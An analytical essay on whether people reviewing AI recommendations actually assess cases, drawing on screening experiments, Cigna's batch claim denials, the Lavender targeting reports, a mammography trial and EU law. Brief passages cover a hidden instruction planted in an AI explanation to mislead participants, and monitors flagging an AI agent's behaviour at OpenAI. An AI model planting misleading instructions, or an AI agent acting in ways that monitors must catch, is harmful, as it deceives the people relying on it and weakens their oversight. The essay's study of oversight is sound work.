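MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, funds technology projects with a social purpose. It received over 2,200 applications for its 2024 challenges, and a first round of screening usually removes about half. Screeners pass or fail each proposal on five criteria. The staff consider three objective: whether the proposal has a prototype, addresses the challenge, and depends on technology. They consider the other two subjective: whether the application is complete and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time.

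In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment on this first round. They randomly picked 48 of the 531 proposals for a health challenge and had GPT-4 judge each one on the five criteria. It recommended passing 20 and failing 28. Of the 228 screeners, 156 were students and 72 were staff members, reviewers and affiliates of MIT Solve, whom the researchers counted as experts. Each screened 10 to 30 proposals.

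Every screener worked in two of three conditions, in random order: no recommendation, the AI's verdict on each criterion, or the verdicts with written reasons. An on-screen clock counted down from two and a half minutes for each proposal. Screeners could open an AI-written summary of the proposal in all three conditions, so the experiment tests the effect of recommendations rather than of AI help in general.

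| | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Agreement when the AI said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement when the AI said fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Decision time compared with no recommendation | – | 0.0 s | −2.0 s |

Screeners in the first column could not see the AI's verdict, so their 54% agreement rate is how often they reached the same answer on their own. Recommendations raised agreement by about 20 percentage points and left decision time almost unchanged. Decisions took roughly two minutes, and the standard errors imply a margin of about 8 seconds either way for both time differences.

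These figures make it unlikely that screeners were quickly copying a large share of the recommendations. Suppose a screener takes 120 seconds per proposal when she works alone, and that she copies the AI's verdict on a random subset of proposals. Copying raises agreement only on the 46% of proposals where she would otherwise have disagreed. To raise agreement from 54% to 73%, she would have to copy on about 41% of proposals. If a copied decision took 15 seconds, her average would drop to 77 seconds. She could keep her average at 120 seconds only by spending more than three minutes on each of the other proposals, which is longer than the countdown.

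A screener could still copy the verdict slowly, by reading half the proposal, looking at the verdict, and adopting it with the countdown nearly at zero. The countdown may also have evened out the times, and Lane and colleagues describe the lack of a difference as consistent with the time limit. The countdown apparently didn't end the task automatically, because they had to exclude some very long times from screeners who had left the page.

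Practice affected decision time far more than the AI did. Screeners were about 25 seconds faster per proposal in their second condition than in their first, regardless of which condition came first. Students were about 13 seconds faster than experts. A supervisor who used these times to look for delegation would mostly have measured how much people sped up as they got used to the task.

### What the written reasons changed

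The reasons made a clear difference only when the AI recommended failing a proposal on subjective grounds. Screeners without recommendations passed 76% of these proposals. The bare recommendation lowered the pass rate by 20 percentage points, and the recommendation with reasons lowered it by 32. When the grounds were objective, the two kinds of recommendation lowered the pass rate by similar amounts (23 and 20 points). Experts and students responded similarly.

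For the subjective failures, screeners took an estimated 7.8 seconds longer with a recommendation alone than with no recommendation, and 5.8 seconds longer with a recommendation and reasons. Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, and they differ by only two seconds. The reasons led screeners to follow the AI noticeably more often, but this difference did not show in their decision times.

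That is surprising given how much screeners had to read. GPT-4 wrote about 200 words of reasons for its verdict on each of the five criteria. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading the reasons for one criterion takes 50 seconds, and reading all five sets takes over four minutes, much longer than the countdown. Screeners may have skipped most of the text. Or they may have read some of it and spent less time on the proposal, or less time guessing why the AI had objected. The total time is consistent with all of these explanations, but a supervisor would care a great deal about which one was correct.

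The reasons also may not explain why the AI reached its verdict. Lane and colleagues describe them as plausible narratives produced by the same text-generating process as the verdict, rather than as insight into the model's workings. A plausible reason can save a screener the time she would have spent guessing, even if it isn't the true one, and she may stop looking for problems with the recommendation.

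Following the AI more often was not in itself a mistake. Judges from MIT Solve separately rated the quality of the proposals, and screeners with bare recommendations were better than unaided screeners at passing the highly rated ones. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the experiment, reports that both groups with AI outperformed unaided screeners, but that the reasons increased compliance without improving quality. It attributes the compliance to how persuasive the reasons were and how consistent they were across the criteria. It also reports some evidence that the reasons led screeners to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

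### Clicks as a measure of engagement

Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks in three of their four sessions to measure how intensively screeners engaged with a proposal. The total number of clicks differed only marginally between the conditions (p = 0.09). If many screeners who received a verdict without an explanation had searched the proposals for one, we might have expected a clearer difference.

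The researchers then looked at how clicks related to decisions. The table gives their coefficients for proposals that the AI recommended failing. Each coefficient is the sum of the parts of its estimate. A negative coefficient means that screeners who clicked more were more likely to fail the proposal, as the AI recommended.

| AI's grounds for failing the proposal | No recommendation | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
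|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.11 |
| Subjective | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.22 |

The abstract of *The Narrative AI Advantage?* says that deeper engagement with the AI's objective failures led to more overrides, especially when screeners saw reasons. The coefficients don't show this. With reasons, the link between clicking and failing a proposal was weaker than it was without a recommendation, but it still pointed towards failing. Screeners who clicked more were therefore, if anything, slightly more likely to do what the AI recommended. (The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper labels the model as one of probabilities but interprets the coefficients as odds. The direction is the same in both readings.)

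The row for subjective failures is more relevant to guessing. More clicks were associated with more failures, and this association was reliably stronger with a bare recommendation than with none. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who saw a bare recommendation searched the proposal to find out why the AI had recommended against it, whereas screeners who were given reasons had less need to. If they are right, some of the extra clicking that looks like scrutiny was an attempt to work out the AI's reasons, and it tended to end in agreement with the AI.

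Other explanations are possible because screeners were not assigned to click more or less. When a screener failed a proposal, the interface prompted them for the failed criterion, which probably added clicks. This could link clicking to failing in every condition, but it would not obviously explain why the link differed between conditions. The researchers also recorded how long screeners spent on particular parts of the application. Those times would be better evidence than clicks of what screeners were reading, but the published analysis of engagement uses only clicks.

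### What happens without a countdown

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports an online experiment with no time limit. The 375 participants in Germany each saw descriptions of four people, with 20 characteristics such as age, education and number of children. They estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. Participants received a £3 fee and could earn up to £6 more for good estimates.

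One group worked alone, and a second saw a single line with the probability an AI suggested. A third saw no suggestion but got the AI's evidence for and against a high income, as bar charts and text. A fourth got both the suggestion and the evidence. The last group could click to open the evidence. This design follows Miller's (2023) proposal that AI systems should help people test their own hypotheses instead of recommending an answer. After the four estimates, Kornowicz asked participants how they had made them and counted how many of the characteristics they named.

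| | Time per estimate | Characteristics named | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 41.3 s | 3.08 | 0.200 |
| Suggestion only | 41.2 s | 2.01 | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 56.4 s | 1.69 | 0.185 |
| Suggestion and evidence | 57.2 s | 1.89 | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 51.7 s | 1.59 | 0.230 |

The error score is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower is better, and somebody who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The differences in this column could be due to chance.

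In the first two rows, participants with a bare suggestion took as long as those without one but named a third fewer characteristics. We would expect this if time spent interpreting the output hid the fact that they spent less time on their own assessment. They may have weighed the description for less time and used the rest to think about the AI's number, for example why it was 70% when they would have said 50%.

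But Kornowicz didn't observe what people looked at. Someone who considered five characteristics and then adjusted her estimate towards the AI's might write only that she had used the AI as a guide. In the group with a bare suggestion, 38% of participants mentioned the AI, and they may have done so instead of listing characteristics. The two groups' times were also equal only in the sample. Judging by the spread within each group, the true difference could be nearly nine seconds in either direction.

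Showing people the evidence added about 15 seconds to their decision time, with or without a suggestion. People who saw the evidence named no more characteristics than people who saw only the suggestion, and their estimates were not reliably better. A supervisor who ranked the five groups by decision time would judge the group with both the suggestion and the evidence the most thoughtful and the group without AI nearly the least, even though the group without AI named the most characteristics.

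In the last group, where participants could choose whether to see the evidence, only 57 of 91 opened it in all four rounds. They were slower to open it in the first round than in later ones, which suggests that they soon got used to the interface. With just four estimates each, though, nobody had much chance to learn how the AI tended to judge people.

### Do explanations slow people down?

Explanations made people slower in Kornowicz's experiment but not at MIT Solve. The countdown is one possible reason. Other studies' findings also vary. Kornowicz cites 2019 studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Slack and colleagues in which people took longer when the system was more transparent. But in an experiment by Le and colleagues (2024), showing evidence for several options without recommending one improved decisions and didn't make them slower.

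The format of an explanation can affect decision time more than its content does. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports an experiment in which people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. Some participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts about the student had influenced it most, shown through coloured highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or a written text. The second decision took 1.9 times as long with highlighting as with the suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with the chart and 4.0 times as long with the text.

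The three formats gave the same kind of information, so the differences in decision time probably come mostly from reading and searching. The highlighting was quick to read because it marked a table that participants had already studied, while participants given the chart first had to find the relevant facts in it. Replacing written explanations with highlighting might therefore halve an office's decision times without changing how carefully its staff judge each case.

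Taking longer did not make people better at spotting bad suggestions. The text explanation took the longest to consider. Among participants with no previous AI experience, those who read it changed their answer to match the AI's in 77% of cases where the AI was right and they had been wrong, and in 73% of cases where the AI was wrong and they had been right.

According to Kornowicz, Carton and colleagues (2020) found that recommendations made decisions slower and that adding an explanation reduced the time again. We would expect this if people puzzle over a bare recommendation and an explanation makes that unnecessary. But Kornowicz also notes that the AI in that study performed worse than the people it advised, so they presumably disagreed with it often. Disagreement slows people down even when they don't have to puzzle over the recommendation.

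### The effect of agreement

In the student experiment, participants' second decision took 54% as long when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. This reduction was about the same for every type of explanation, so the effects of agreement and explanation type on decision time can be multiplied. In the table, 1.0 is the time participants took to consider a suggestion that contradicted their first answer and came without an explanation.

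| | AI disagrees | AI agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| With highlighting | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| With bar chart | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| With text | 4.0 | 2.2 |

People took about twice as long to confirm their answer when the AI agreed and its suggestion came with a text as to reconsider their answer when a bare suggestion contradicted it. A supervisor who compared only the times would probably mistake the extra time for closer scrutiny of the AI's suggestion.

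In most workplaces the recommendation appears together with the case, and nobody records what the person would have decided alone. A quick approval in the log can therefore look like delegation even if the system only confirmed what the person already thought.

Average decision times can also fall when a system improves, because it agrees with its user more often. Suppose a claims handler takes 20 seconds to deal with a recommendation that contradicts her view and 54% of that, or 10.8 seconds, to deal with one that matches it. If the system agrees with her on 60% of claims, she averages about 14.5 seconds. If an update raises agreement to 90%, her average falls by about a fifth, to 11.7 seconds, although she handles each kind of recommendation exactly as before.

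People have good reason to move on quickly when the AI agrees with them, because a matching second opinion is evidence that both are right. In the student experiment, participants' first answers were right about 65% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, a shared answer would be right about 84% of the time. When they disagreed, the AI would be right only about 59% of the time, so another look would be much more useful. But some students' outcomes are hard for everyone to predict, which makes shared mistakes more common than this calculation assumes.

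Moving on quickly leaves those shared mistakes uncorrected. Once the AI had agreed with an answer, participants changed it in only 0.68% of cases. In part of the experiment, the explanation of one AI suggestion included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. All the participants in this part had first given the right answer, and the AI had agreed. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction.

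The researchers first took this as a sign that hardly anyone had done the task seriously. But participants were about as accurate as people who had done it in a laboratory, and their final answers were right 75% of the time when given in under two seconds, compared with 67% when they took more than 20 seconds. Most likely, the fast answers were mostly to easy cases, where the AI's recommendation matched the participants' own judgement. People had skipped the explanation after making that judgement, which is different from accepting a recommendation without making one.

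### How to measure the guessing

None of these experiments separately measures the time people spend puzzling over an unexplained recommendation, and there is little evidence that this time is often long. At MIT Solve, people given recommendations alone took about as long as people who were also given reasons, and in the other two experiments they were faster. So reading an explanation usually seems to take at least as long as the guessing it saves. But the participants in those two experiments were members of the public doing short online tasks, and they may have puzzled less than a claims handler who has to defend a refusal to the customer.

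Comparing total decision times with and without a recommendation can't show whether people spend less time on their own assessment. If a recommendation adds 2 seconds, people may have spent 2 seconds interpreting it and as long as before on their own assessment, or 15 seconds interpreting it and 13 fewer on their own assessment. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a group that gets the same recommendation but has almost nothing to interpret.

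One way to create such a group is to teach people short codes in advance. For example, insurance staff could learn that "L" means the customer reported the damage late and "D" means the documents contradict each other, and practise until they recognise a dozen codes at a glance. The researchers would then randomly assign them to decide claims with no recommendation, with only "refuse" or "pay", or with the same verdict and a code. Everyone would learn the codes so that training couldn't explain differences between the groups. Each claim should fit on one screen, because otherwise a code would save people time searching the file as well as time guessing the reason for the verdict.

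Suppose the group without recommendations takes 40 seconds per claim, the group with bare verdicts takes 42, and the group with codes takes 27. Reading a familiar code takes almost no time, so people given bare verdicts spend about 15 seconds guessing. People given codes are 13 seconds faster than those without recommendations because they spend that much less time on their own assessment. Comparing only the first two groups would show a difference of 2 seconds and hide both effects.

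This calculation assumes that people with codes assess the claims as thoroughly as people with bare verdicts. The codes might lead them to look less closely, as the written reasons may have done at MIT Solve. The researchers could test this by including some wrong recommendations. If people with codes followed more of these than people with bare verdicts, part of the 15 seconds saved would come from less assessment, not just less guessing.

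To control for whether participants already agree with a recommendation, the researchers could have them decide the same claims without recommendations a few weeks earlier, long enough before to have forgotten most of them. The researchers would then know roughly which recommendations matched each person's own view and could compare the groups separately for agreement and disagreement. There should be no time limit, since one could hide differences in decision time.

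If times varied between people as much as they did in Kornowicz's experiment, a study with an 80% chance of detecting 15 seconds of guessing would need about 50 people per group. One with the same chance of detecting 5 seconds would need more than 400 per group.

The experiment should also run long enough to show whether handlers eventually stop guessing. A handler who has seen several hundred recommendations may know what the system usually objects to and no longer need to guess. With the numbers above, her time would gradually fall from 42 seconds to 27 even if her own assessment stayed the same. Her supervisor would see her get faster each month and could easily conclude that she had stopped reading the claims.

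## Review times in workplaces and in law

Researchers in an experiment can count the wrong recommendations that people follow. Supervisors, journalists and courts often know only how long a decision took, and sometimes they have only a worker's memory of that. A short enough time can still prove that the worker didn't assess a document, because nobody can assess a document in less time than it takes to read it.

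### The reading-time floor

A review was incomplete if it took less time than a fast reader would need to read the material. For example, a fire claim with 1,200 words of documents would take five minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, or two and a half minutes at twice that speed. A handler who opened the claim for the first time and approved it eight seconds later could not have read the whole file, because even at the faster speed she would have had time for only about 64 words.

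Most short decision times are much weaker evidence than times below the floor, which is the least time a complete review can take. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, handlers had properly assessed a plain claim in 24 of the 42 decisions that took under ten seconds. If the floor is set correctly, every decision that falls below it was made without a complete review.

But the measured time must include all the time she spent on the file, including any reading she did the day before. The minimum reading time also depends on what she needed to read. Eight seconds is too short to read 1,200 words but long enough to read the one line that shows the policy had expired. Delegation in the strict sense requires that she made no assessment at all, and the time would prove that only if it were too short to read even one relevant line.

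A review time too short for reading the file doesn't explain why a reviewer skipped it. She may have trusted the system's recommendation, or had a quota that left her eight seconds. She may also approve every claim whatever the system recommends, in which case she hasn't adopted its recommendation.

A review time above the minimum needed to read a claim does not by itself show that the reviewer read it. A reviewer who had a claim open for six minutes may have read it, or may have been on the phone.

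The floor works for averages too. If reading a file takes at least m seconds, every file that somebody reads uses up at least m seconds of the total. When decisions take t seconds on average, then

share of files read ≤ t / m

If handlers averaged 30 seconds per file and reading one in full took at least 150 seconds, they could have read at most a fifth of the files in full, though the formula doesn't show which ones.

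### Cigna's batch denials

The best-known case involves the American health insurer Cigna. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents. Cigna's system, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each illness. When a claim didn't match, the system marked it for denial, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches.

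Regulators told the reporters that these doctors, known as medical directors, were expected to examine the patient's records, review the coverage policy and use their expertise before refusing a claim on medical grounds. Nobody has published a minimum time for this, but the choice of minimum hardly affects the conclusion.

| Assumed minimum time to review a claim | Largest share that doctors could have reviewed | Claims out of 300,000 |
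|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 24% | 72,000 |
| 10 s | 12% | 36,000 |
| 30 s | 4% | 12,000 |
| 60 s | 2% | 6,000 |

The average could be wrong, since the article doesn't explain how Cigna measured it. One former Cigna doctor gave a much lower figure: about 10 seconds for 50 claims. Denial counts provide a check that doesn't depend on timing reviews. According to a company scorecard, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked 40 eight-hour days and done nothing else, she would have had 9.5 seconds per claim.

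Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they determine who pays rather than whether the patient gets care.

The evidence that doctors didn't assess most of these claims is therefore strong, but it is much weaker evidence that they trusted the system too much. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed the PxDx claims, and that requiring them to would be an "administrative hassle". Former executives said that having a nurse and a doctor process a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. The company had decided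 that individual review wasn't worth the money, so a doctor who had no faith in the list could have taken the same 1.2 seconds.

Before Cigna added a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it paid every claim for that test without looking at the patient's file. Those reviews would also have been shorter than the minimum review time, but patients had no reason to complain about being approved.

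One of the denials shows that a longer review does not guarantee a better decision. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying that the records showed no earlier deficiency. This review presumably took well over the minimum time, since the letter discussed his records. An outside reviewer then found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

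Patients have sued Cigna. In its motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits, Cigna called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the plaintiffs misunderstood how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". The judge dismissed some of the legal claims but let others proceed, because Cigna's terms require a medical director to evaluate whether care is necessary, as Courthouse News reported. On that reasoning, the plaintiffs' case depends on whether a doctor evaluated the insurance claims, and the 1.2 seconds matters as evidence that none did. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

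### The 20-second checks in Gaza

The figure of 20 seconds for the Israeli army's Lavender system is one anonymous intelligence officer's estimate of his own routine, and no published log confirms it. He was one of six officers whose testimony Yuval Abraham reported in an investigation for the magazine +972 in April 2024. The officers said that Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, up to 37,000 of them at its peak. Utrecht University quotes the officer as saying that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target" and check dozens a day, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

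According to the passage reproduced in Longreads (2024), the officers used those seconds to make sure the target was male, and the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the system had marked someone.

The army disputes this account. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the army describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and rejects "outright" the claim that its AI tools form part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The Conversation reports that the army also says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. In its own description of its procedures, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) says that a trained human analyst must always identify the target and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve it.

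Whether 20 seconds is too short depends on which review the officer was supposed to carry out. It may be plenty of time to check whether a target is male. But a person can read only about 80 words in that time, which is hardly enough for an independent examination of the intelligence on whether somebody belongs to an armed group. If the officer's account is accurate and nobody else made that examination, the review did not meet the standard the army describes. Both accounts could still be true, because the army's statements are mostly about what its rules require, while the officer described what he did.

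The reason for the short checks is also uncertain. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. The figures alone don't show that the officer lacked time. He did dozens of checks a day at 20 seconds each, and even 100 would take only 33 minutes. But he may have had other duties, or superiors who wanted each answer immediately.

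They also don't show that he thought the system was nearly always right. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* reports that, according to the investigation, the army knew of errors in about 10% of cases. In Lijo's model, a short check despite a known error rate of 10% means that checking takes a lot of effort or that the person deciding how long to check bears little of the harm from a mistake. In these decisions, nearly all of the harm from mistakes fell on other people.

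### Less reading without more missed cancer

Less review time doesn't always mean worse decisions. Breast screening provides good evidence, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers they missed. Researchers count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Some of these grew after the last screening, but doctors missed others that were already there.

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI support. Two radiologists read every exam in the group without AI, as is usual in Europe. In the AI group, the AI gave each exam a risk score, and a second radiologist read only the exams with the highest scores. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group.

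In the final results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit set in advance. Screening with AI also detected a larger share of cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%.

The trial measured the number of readings, not how long each took. Most of the saving came from the organisers' decision to drop the second reading of low-risk exams, which is explicit delegation. A radiologist's log could have shown the same time per exam as before, even though total human attention per woman had fallen by nearly half. The study of three-dimensional breast scans discussed earlier measured reading time in seconds, but such studies use a fixed set of scans whose diagnosis the researchers already know, so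 they can't follow patients to see which cancers are found later.

Although we can't conclude from the MASAI trial that a radiologist who speeds up will miss no more cancers, the trial shows that an organisation can cut review time a great deal and still check whether patients are worse off. Appeals did not give Cigna a comparable way to find its mistakes. In one document, the company estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

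### When the employer sets the time

Patent examination shows how shorter review times can affect decisions when no system recommends an answer. In the United States, examiners get a set number of hours for each application, and promotion reduces that number. Frakes and Wasserman used these promotions to study how time affects examination. According to Naito's (2026) summary in *Flow-by-Flow*, after a promotion that cut their hours, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

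Promoted examiners probably granted less valid patents because they had too little time to find reasons to refuse applications. Their greater experience could explain why they search less, since they may know better where to look, but it does not readily explain why their patents are less valid.

If an office introduced automated recommendations and cut hours at the same time, its records would show faster decisions, less searching and more approvals. A supervisor could easily attribute all three changes to the recommendations. To separate the two causes, the office would have to change one without the other.

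Naito expresses the limit on an organisation as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the time needed to review one properly, and C is the reviewing time available. If V × L is larger than C, reviewers have to skip some cases or read them all less thoroughly. At five minutes per claim, Cigna's 300,000 denials would have needed 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full-time for two months. At 1.2 seconds each, they took 100 hours.

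Reviewers can end up with less time per case without anyone deciding to cut review. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If applications stayed at that level and total examiner hours did not change, the average time per application would eventually fall by 63%, even if examiners' attitudes stayed the same.

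Managers may not notice the harm, because they learn only about the errors that reviewers catch. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a month, 5% of them contain an error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 40 and miss 10. If the number of cases doubles and reviewers with half as much time per case catch only 40% of the errors, managers still see 40 caught errors, but reviewers now miss 60.

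Hiring more reviewers helps only for a limited time if the number of cases keeps growing. Naito calculates that when the total work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they can't keep up. The assumptions in Naito's model are untested, and it applies to places like patent offices, where anybody can submit more work. An insurer or hospital has more control over how many cases reach each reviewer.

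### How European law treats time

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This rule would be easy to avoid if any human signature were enough, so the European data protection authorities state in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement must be meaningful rather than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

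The guidelines set no minimum review time, but because reviewers must consider all the relevant data, the minimum time needed to read it can be used in a legal argument. If a reviewer approved a refusal in eight seconds and the relevant data takes at least two minutes to read, she can't have considered all of it unless she had read it before. Taking ten minutes wouldn't by itself show that she met the requirement.

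Courts have also looked at evidence other than review times. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led a bank to refuse a consumer loan.

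That tests how far the outcome depends on the score, which is closer to reliance than to decision time. But a loan officer who reads every file will also nearly always agree with the score if the files usually support the same decision.

In another case from 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court found that Uber had not shown their involvement to be more than symbolic. Uber therefore had to show what its staff had contributed, and a log of review times would have been at most part of that evidence. Neither ruling sets a minimum review time.

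Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR in describing what a reviewer must be able to do. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. People overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, but neither article specifies a review time.

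Time could still matter under these rules, because a person with ten seconds per case may be unable to do what Article 14 describes. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a 2025 seminar of researchers in law, psychology and computing listed time and resources among the conditions for effective oversight. Participants discussed several ways to measure effectiveness, including whether people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight procedures, and how good the long-term results are. In her talk there, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg noted that the Act contains few specifications on technical design and lets the provider determine suitable measures.

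The Act comes closest to requiring a time log in Article 12. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must record when each use started and ended. The recorded period isn't necessarily the time a person spent checking a match.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). No court has therefore had to decide whether a very short review breaches Article 14.

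### Proposals to log review time

Several proposals from 2026 would have organisations keep better records of human review. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for systems of AI programs that act on their own, would record who approved an action and with what authority, what information that person saw, what they decided and any changes they made. It would also record the "time", which could mean only the time of day. To work out how long the review took, an organisation would also need to record when the information appeared on the screen.

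*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a time-based measure for software security. If a person has to approve each action, the time available must be longer than a competent reviewer needs, and the organisation should track the median review time against that standard. If there isn't enough time, Ghanem would let the system act within limits that a person has set in advance, and check a sample of its actions afterwards. The organisation would then be delegating openly instead of keeping an approval step that nobody can carry out properly.

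The median review time is a poor way to find unread files. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 51 cases and two seconds on each of the other 49 has a median of five minutes. Counting the reviews shorter than the minimum time would reveal all 49.

A log can also measure how long staff take to respond to a problem, rather than how long they spend reading. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, want AI developers to report how long staff take to deal with problems that automated monitors flag in the work of AI agents. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Shorter times are better here, because the agent may carry on until staff act. However, a company could improve its figures by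 reading the flagged material less carefully. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals, rather than timing reviews, to find out whether staff exercise their own judgement.

Review-time logs are more useful over months than for a single case. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 14 expert interviews, concludes that operators review an AI agent's output less critically as it proves useful, and gradually give up authority they never meant to transfer. A steady fall in review times could reflect this, but it could also mean that a handler no longer has to guess the system's reasons.

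*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered a record and still not establish the fact that matters in law. For example, a log can reliably show that a claim was on the screen for six minutes, but a court might still not know whether the handler considered the relevant data.

Legislators could go beyond logging and require a minimum time per case, but people can wait without thinking, as they can when a system disables the "approve" button. Suppose that 40 of a claims handler's 100 approvals take five seconds each, so her supervisor can be confident that she didn't read those claims. If a new rule makes her keep each claim open for at least a minute and she spends the extra 55 seconds looking at her phone, the office loses about 37 minutes of her work and the only clear evidence in the log that she wasn't reading.

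A rule about caseloads would be harder to satisfy by waiting. Suppose an office has ten handlers who can each spend six hours a day on review, and each claim takes at least five minutes to read. They can read at most 720 claims a day. If the office assigns them 2,000, at least 1,280 will go out without a full reading, however conscientious the handlers are. An inspector could work this out from the number of staff, the number of claims and the length of the files, without timing anyone. If the office assigned 600 claims instead, the inspector would know only that the handlers had enough time to read them.

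## Measures that can confirm or rule out delegation

By Bayes' rule, how strongly a short decision time suggests that a claims handler delegated the decision depends on how common such times are among delegated and among considered decisions. Suppose that 60% of delegated decisions and 20% of considered ones take under ten seconds. Fast decisions are then three times as common among delegated decisions, so a fast decision triples the odds of delegation:

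odds after a fast decision = odds before × 60% / 20%

If handlers delegate 30% of all decisions, a fast decision raises the odds of delegation from 30:70 to 90:70, a probability of 56%. If they delegate only 10%, the odds rise from 10:90 to 30:90, a probability of 25%, and handlers actually considered three out of four fast decisions. A slow decision halves the odds (40% / 80%), so in the office with 30% delegation, the probability falls from 30% to 18%.

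An office has to estimate both rates for each task. If simpler claims come in and 40% of considered decisions take under ten seconds, a fast decision multiplies the odds of delegation by only 1.5, and the probability falls from 56% to 39%. To estimate the rate for delegated decisions, the office could ask some handlers to copy recommendations on practice claims, although people who copy on instruction may be quicker than people who hesitate first. To estimate the rate for considered decisions, it needs claims that handlers clearly assessed with the recommendation on the screen. It also needs the overall share of delegated decisions, which is what the supervisor wanted to find out. All three estimates require evidence other than decision times.

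### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give people some wrong recommendations and count how many they follow. Some industries already test their staff in a similar way. As Pistillo and colleagues describe, the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results only the inspectors know.

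A handler who rejects a planted error probably didn't copy that recommendation. But a handler who follows one may have assessed the claim and made a mistake of her own, so the office also needs to know how often handlers get the same claims wrong without a recommendation. If d is the share of recommendations that handlers copy, and e is their error rate on these claims when they work alone, the share of wrong recommendations they follow is

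f = d + (1 − d)e

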